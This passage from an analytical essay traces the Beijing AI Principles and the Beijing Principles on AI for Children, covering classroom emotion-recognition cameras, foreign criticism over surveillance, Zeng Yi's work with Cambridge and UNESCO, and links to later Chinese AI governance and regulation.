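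The Beijing text's "Control Risks" principle takes a precautionary approach, and in this the text was arguably ahead of UNICEF's draft. Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* welcomed the draft but wanted it to be more precautionary. UNICEF later made a similar case about regulation in its 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, which warns against a "wait-and-see" policy because harm to children may be harder to undo than to prevent.

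### Cameras that read emotions in class

Zeng criticized classroom surveillance again in November 2020, in his slides on human-AI symbiosis. This time he placed the criticism directly after a slide of the 19 Children's Principles, under the question of what kind of AI people were creating for the next generation.

Zeng's main concern was how long the surveillance would last. A child who starts school under such cameras might spend close to 20 years with software analysing their emotions and thinking in real time. He argued that students should improve their behaviour through observation, reflection and education, and that the cameras had changed relations between teachers and students "in a bad and unreliable way". He thought some students might want nothing to do with AI as a profession, and others might take revenge by inventing technology to defeat surveillance, but the slides offer no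 data for these predictions. He noted that such systems had emerged in America and the EU as well as in China.

Suppose a primary school installs cameras that label each pupil as happy, bored or distracted and send the teacher a score. The Children's Principles are firmer about this case than the 2019 text was about the lecture hall.

The dignity principle weighs against the system, because a permanent score for boredom could easily damage a child's self-esteem, but a vendor could reply that the software helps teachers notice a child's emotions and respond to them. The privacy principle is harder to satisfy. The school would have to show that the recording is necessary even though teachers can already see who is bored. It would also need consent from guardians and have to let families refuse. Because the cameras film the whole room, if one family refused, the school would have to keep that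 child out of view, block the analysis of that child's face or switch the system off. A pupil who leaves the school could also ask it to erase the recordings.

The strongest objection to the cameras concerns their long-term effects. Nobody knows what years of emotional monitoring do to a child, and the Control Risks principle requires unusually reliable technology because of that uncertainty. Emotion recognition could not meet this requirement in 2020. UNICEF described the methods of the time as questionable scientifically and, in many cases, ethically, though it saw some scope for detecting moods and emerging mental health problems under highly controlled conditions, which an ordinary classroom does not provide. Under the Be Sustainable principle, a school also should not sacrifice a child's development for a quick rise in attentiveness.

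Zeng himself acknowledged that AI might help detect bullying among pupils, by teachers or online. Under the Safety Protection principle, AI should also help protect children from violence. But a system can detect a fight in a corridor without scoring the mood of everyone in a lesson. On balance, the Children's Principles effectively rule out routine emotion scoring, though not explicitly, and leave room for narrower uses that a school can justify.

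Some endorsers worked close to this technology. In the national programme, Megvii's field was image sensing and TAL's was smart education, and a classroom camera system combines the two. This does not show that either company sold a system of the kind Zeng criticised, and his slides name no vendor. In July 2019 Megvii (2019) published its own core principles for AI, which included human oversight and a promise to follow "generally-accepted ethical principles". Endorsing the Children's Principles made that promise more specific for children. But the Children's Principles do not assign anyone to inspect endorsers' products, and they have no procedure for removing an endorser that breaks them.

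### The text in later work on child rights

The later literature on AI and child rights rarely mentions the Children's Principles. Wang and colleagues mapped guidelines from around the world as they relate to children, but the Beijing text is not among their 46 references. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has sections on the initiatives of UNICEF, the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and others, but none on Beijing's. *SproutBench* (2025), which presents a test of how safely language models treat young users, names the UNICEF guidance and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as the foundations of the field.

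ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, which UNICEF, UNESCO and other bodies signed in November 2025, also does not list the Beijing text in its endnotes. That alone proves little, because the notes refer almost entirely to UN documents and treaties. UNICEF's online account of how it prepared the latest edition of its guidance does not mention the Beijing text either. UNICEF's *AI for children* does list Zeng on the project's expert advisory group, though he was not on the board that advised on the 2020 draft. Any influence he has had at UNICEF may come more from his standing as a researcher than from the Beijing text.

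UNICEF published the third edition of its *Guidance on AI and children* in 2025. It sets out ten requirements, the first of which is now regulation, oversight and compliance. It covers subjects that the 2020 Beijing Principles on AI for Children did not address, including AI companions, sexual abuse images made with AI, child labour in the AI supply chain and the use of AI in war.

The approach to AI companions has changed. The Beijing text tries to prevent "obsession" with AI by educating children and their caregivers. The 2025 ITU statement instead holds makers responsible for building in safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment when a system imitates human interaction. This seems better, given Zeng's own argument that children have trouble recognising the risks.

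Involving children and developing practical tools remain difficult even for organisations with more resources than BAAI's working group. In July 2026 UNICEF brought together 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, on the sidelines of a UN meeting in Geneva. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that they accepted the importance of child rights but asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards that product teams could use. They were also unsure whether children should help to test AI systems, and what safeguards this would require.

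UN China's *How Chinese Technology Companies Apply Principles of Responsible Innovation for Children* (2026) includes four case studies of products from Tencent, Baidu, the coding school Walnut Coding and the education company YBC. UNICEF's China office supported the studies, which were inspired by UNICEF's international research on responsible technology for children. None of the four companies had endorsed the Children's Principles.

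## How were the documents received abroad, and what came of them?

Commentators abroad wrote mainly about the 2019 text, and many treated it as evidence about the Chinese government. On 31 May 2019, six days after the release, MIT Technology Review published "Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?", which suggested that the principles "might signal a willingness from Beijing" to rethink its use of AI. The article acknowledged that readers could easily dismiss the talk of privacy and freedom as disingenuous, but described such openness in Chinese policy circles as surprising. The law firm CMS repeated this reading in a 2019 post with the same title and called the openness encouraging.

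TechNode was more positive about the content, finding more substance in the Beijing text than in the OECD recommendation because the Beijing drafters separated research, use and governance and acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. This was a little unfair to the OECD, since TechNode described the OECD principles as single sentences, which is true of the short summaries but not of the recommendation itself. TechNode argued more convincingly that BAAI, by publishing in English, gave foreigners something they could respond to, whereas Tencent and Baidu had discussed AI ethics mostly in Chinese for a domestic audience.

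Danit Gal's essay for Nesta was the most favourable. She stressed the principles' practical focus, long-term outlook and use of Chinese philosophy. But she rated the industry alliance's draft pledge of May 2019 higher on enforcement, because it called for ethical reviews and industry supervision.

### The surveillance objection

TechNode thought the drafters probably wrote in good faith, but found it "hard to take them seriously" given how China was using AI. It cited Skynet and Sharp Eyes, two government camera programmes, and a 2018 paper, partly funded by a state science foundation, on models that identify people's ethnicity. Better engineering would not resolve this complaint, because a developer can satisfy a fairness principle by making face recognition equally accurate for every ethnic group, and the police can then use that accuracy to single one group out.

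MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, made the fullest version of the objection in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021). It found genuine concern for AI ethics alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, and tried to explain how China's leaders reconcile the two. In the leaders' view, security and stability are the highest collective goods and come before individual privacy. The party can therefore use AI against people it regards as a terrorist threat, such as Uighurs in Xinjiang, while also trying to keep AI from harming the majority.

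Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, argued that Chinese privacy rules similarly protected people as consumers but hardly at all as citizens. The rules contained exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests". European data protection law also has a public-interest exemption, but European courts can review how governments use it, whereas Chinese courts answer to the legislature and in practice to the party. The Beijing AI Principles call for privacy to be "sufficiently respected" but do not specify whether this duty applies to the state.

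One reply is that researchers wrote the text and are not responsible for the central government's conduct. TechNode itself noted that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it. MERICS, though critical, warned against seeing all Chinese academic work on ethics as driven by the state's aims. The reply is fair to Zeng, who publicly criticised the monitoring of students, but it is weaker for BAAI, which has state backing. TechNode thought the science ministry had "very likely" approved the text. It gave no evidence, but the guess is reasonable given that backing. Megvii, a founding member of BAAI, was also among the firms that MERICS associated with software for tracking minorities.

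The reply also weakens the hopeful reading in MIT Technology Review. If the drafters spoke only for themselves, their text is little evidence of whether Beijing was rethinking its use of AI. If they spoke for the government, critics may fairly hold the government's conduct against them. Their position was most likely in between: officials tolerated the text and probably welcomed it, but the drafters had no authority over the police.

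Later critics kept to the same theme. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Gabbott wrote that the Beijing text echoed human rights law, but that the surveillance of minorities showed how far China was from full implementation. By 2026 critics were also writing about language models and public debate. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* described content controls that can persist when developers abroad adapt a Chinese model. The Human Rights Foundation, in *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026), warned against mistaking the absence of visible opposition to AI in China for public consensus.

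### What kind of document is it?

Academic comparisons mostly find the content familiar. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, found a "remarkable similarity" to the framework that European and OECD documents share. But its comparison table covers only the Beijing principles for research and development, and omits the governance principles on jobs, an AI race and superintelligence, where the text is most distinctive. Roberts and colleagues also saw some similarity to Western principles, but expected different results in practice because Chinese institutions and culture differ.

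Scholars agree less about who was behind the text. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022) first lists it among three "government-backed" documents and later attributes it to the private sector "with governmental endorsement". *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) treats it as non-commercial, including it in a sample of 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations that was drawn up to exclude private companies. "Non-commercial" describes BAAI better than "private sector", but it omits the state's role.

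Some foreign accounts also describe wider consultation on the text than the Chinese sources do. A British government blog post, FCDO (2019), reported that the drafters had consulted Peking and Tsinghua universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Gal described a "multi-stakeholder consultative process", and MERICS described a deliberation among universities and companies. None of them names a participant or a meeting, and they may have inferred the consultation from the list of endorsers. Gal's account deserves the most weight because she worked with Zeng's circle, but it does not show what anyone changed in the text.

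More recent work often compares whole national systems, in which a voluntary text matters little. Du (2025) classed China's approach as state-centric in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a dissertation on the European Union, the United States, China and the IEEE, an engineering association. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the regulatory approaches Du coded in the Chinese documents. A foreign reader in 2019 could reasonably study Chinese AI governance through its statements of principle, but by 2025 there was a good deal of law to read instead.

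### Cambridge, UNESCO and Zeng's own standing

On 4 November 2019, Zeng and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price opened the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing. CASIA and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence signed a memorandum, according to the ChinUK Centre. A British embassy official, a deputy director of BAAI and an official from a research centre of the science ministry attended the opening.

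The centre was probably not a result of the Beijing AI Principles, since the plan for it seems to be older. ChinUK Centre's *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019) is dated 24 April 2019, a month before the principles' release, although someone may have edited the page later. The principles may still have helped the partnership. Gal, who wrote the warmest foreign assessment of the principles, was part of this network, as an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre and a speaker at the first joint workshop.

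The partnership's main publication is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), whose five authors include Zeng. They argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people suppose. As evidence, they cited the Beijing text's wording on privacy, dignity, fairness and transparency, which overlaps substantially with principles elsewhere. They accepted that countries may interpret the same words differently or differ on whether privacy or security comes first.

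ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answered that cooperation does not require agreement on basic values. People with different philosophies can support the same practical rule for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. They gave the example of human rights, which both Western and Buddhist thinkers can justify, though they disagree about the place of the human being in the cosmos. Wong had objected that norms reached this way may be too thin to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm supported by several traditions should be more robust than one supported by a single tradition.

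This is a good argument for talking, but it does not answer the surveillance objection. To show that China takes privacy seriously, the paper cites more than 100 apps that the government banned in 2019 for mishandling personal data. Roberts and colleagues accept that the government restrains companies, but object that nobody restrains the government. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge deep disagreements about the relationship between the individual and the state, and suggest clearing up misunderstandings first. Because Zeng co-wrote the paper, it is also not independent support for his text.

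The best evidence of influence abroad comes from UNESCO, where Zeng served on the expert group that drafted its recommendation on AI ethics. According to Zhu, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". Both ideas appear in the Beijing AI Principles. The final text, which all 193 member states adopted, instead uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It keeps the related idea that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

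Zhu relies on one Chinese account for this episode, so the details call for some caution. If that account is right, an idea from the 2019 text reached a global agreement because Zeng was present, though without its original name and much of its philosophy. Nothing Zhu writes suggests that the drafters worked from the Beijing document.

His other posts are evidence of his personal standing. Jia records that he was on a World Health Organization expert group by October 2020. A biography for the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 also lists him as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The principles may have made him better known, but neither source connects them to any appointment. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, counts as one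 of its signals his signature on a call to pause giant AI experiments, which was also a personal act.

### The eight Governance Principles

The Beijing text's strongest domestic link is with the national Governance Principles, which came out 23 days later, on 17 June 2019. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the expert committee that wrote them, and its members included Zeng and executives from the retailer JD.com and from Megvii. This table compares the English version of the Governance Principles on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website with the Beijing text.

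| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | "data and service revocation mechanisms" | "authorization and revocation mechanisms" for personal privacy |
| Market power | Avoid "data/platform monopolies" | Avoid "data and platform monopolies" |
| Advanced AI | Continuous research on the risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Continuous research on the risks of a "higher level of AI" |
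| Long-term aim | AI that will "always be beneficial to society and nature" | AI that will "always be beneficial for human society" |
| Harmony | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | "human-machine harmony" |

All five parallels also appear in a second translation, AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), so they do not depend on one translator's choices. Together with Jia's statement that Zeng jointly led the drafting of both documents, they make a connection very likely.

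The direction of influence is harder to establish. The releases were only 23 days apart, so the two drafting processes almost certainly overlapped, and wording could have passed either way. Some of it could also have come from earlier sources, such as Zeng's 2018 study or the government's own vocabulary. The evidence for a shared drafter is stronger than the evidence that one finished text influenced the other.

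The committee also left out some of the most distinctive parts of the Beijing text: its mentions of AGI and superintelligence, its warning about a malicious AI race, and its call for caution about applications that threaten jobs. The national version adds a call for accountability mechanisms that make the responsibilities of developers and users clear, and makes "social security" (AGORA has "societal security") a premise of AI development. MERICS understands that phrase as stability and collective wellbeing as the Communist Party defines them.

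In his 2020 interview with Jia, Zeng presented the Beijing text as groundwork for the national principles, although the Beijing text came first. By then Beijing was one of 11 pilot zones working on local versions of AI principles and rules. His description fits that period but poorly describes what happened in May 2019.

Chinese scholars soon referred to the national Governance Principles more often than to the Beijing AI Principles. Zhu reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics in leading Chinese social science journals, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, and found that 110 referred to some set of guidelines. The Governance Principles appeared in 21 articles and the Beijing AI Principles in fewer. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37, and the EU's data protection regulation in 43. The scholars proposed new legislation more often than new ethical principles.

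### Later Chinese rules

China now has binding rules on several matters covered in the two Beijing documents, but this overlap is weak evidence that the documents influenced the rules. For example, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data, while the Beijing AI Principles provide for withdrawal only in unexpected circumstances. Zhu notes that the law resembles the EU's data protection regulation, which is a more obvious model.

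Public anger has a better-documented role in regulation than the Beijing AI Principles do. MERICS describes how the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy and copyright almost as soon as it appeared in August 2019. Regulators ordered the company behind it to make corrections, and the authorities then issued rules requiring online services to label content made with deep learning. A visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its face recognition gates in the same year and won. Both cases have a dated complaint and a dated official response, but nobody has documented a comparable link between the Principles and a regulation.

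Ethics review is the policy closest to something Zeng asked for, since he supported ethics committees in his 2020 interview. Trial measures from the science ministry and other bodies, in force since December 2023, require institutions to set up a review committee if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. In 2026 the government also began a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services, starting in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI applications (China Daily, 2026). If any of the 2019 documents foreshadowed this policy, it was the industry alliance's pledge, which mentioned ethics committees when the Beijing AI Principles did not.

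The State Council's regulations on protecting minors online took effect in January 2024. They cover personal data and internet addiction, two concerns of the Children's Principles. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services, which would require a guardian's consent before a minor uses an AI for emotional companionship. Both sets of rules can be explained more simply by earlier regulation than by the Children's Principles. Chinese regulators had limited children's gaming hours in November 2019, ten months before BAAI released the Children's Principles, and privacy laws commonly require parental consent. Since 2000, American law has required it for websites that collect data from young children.
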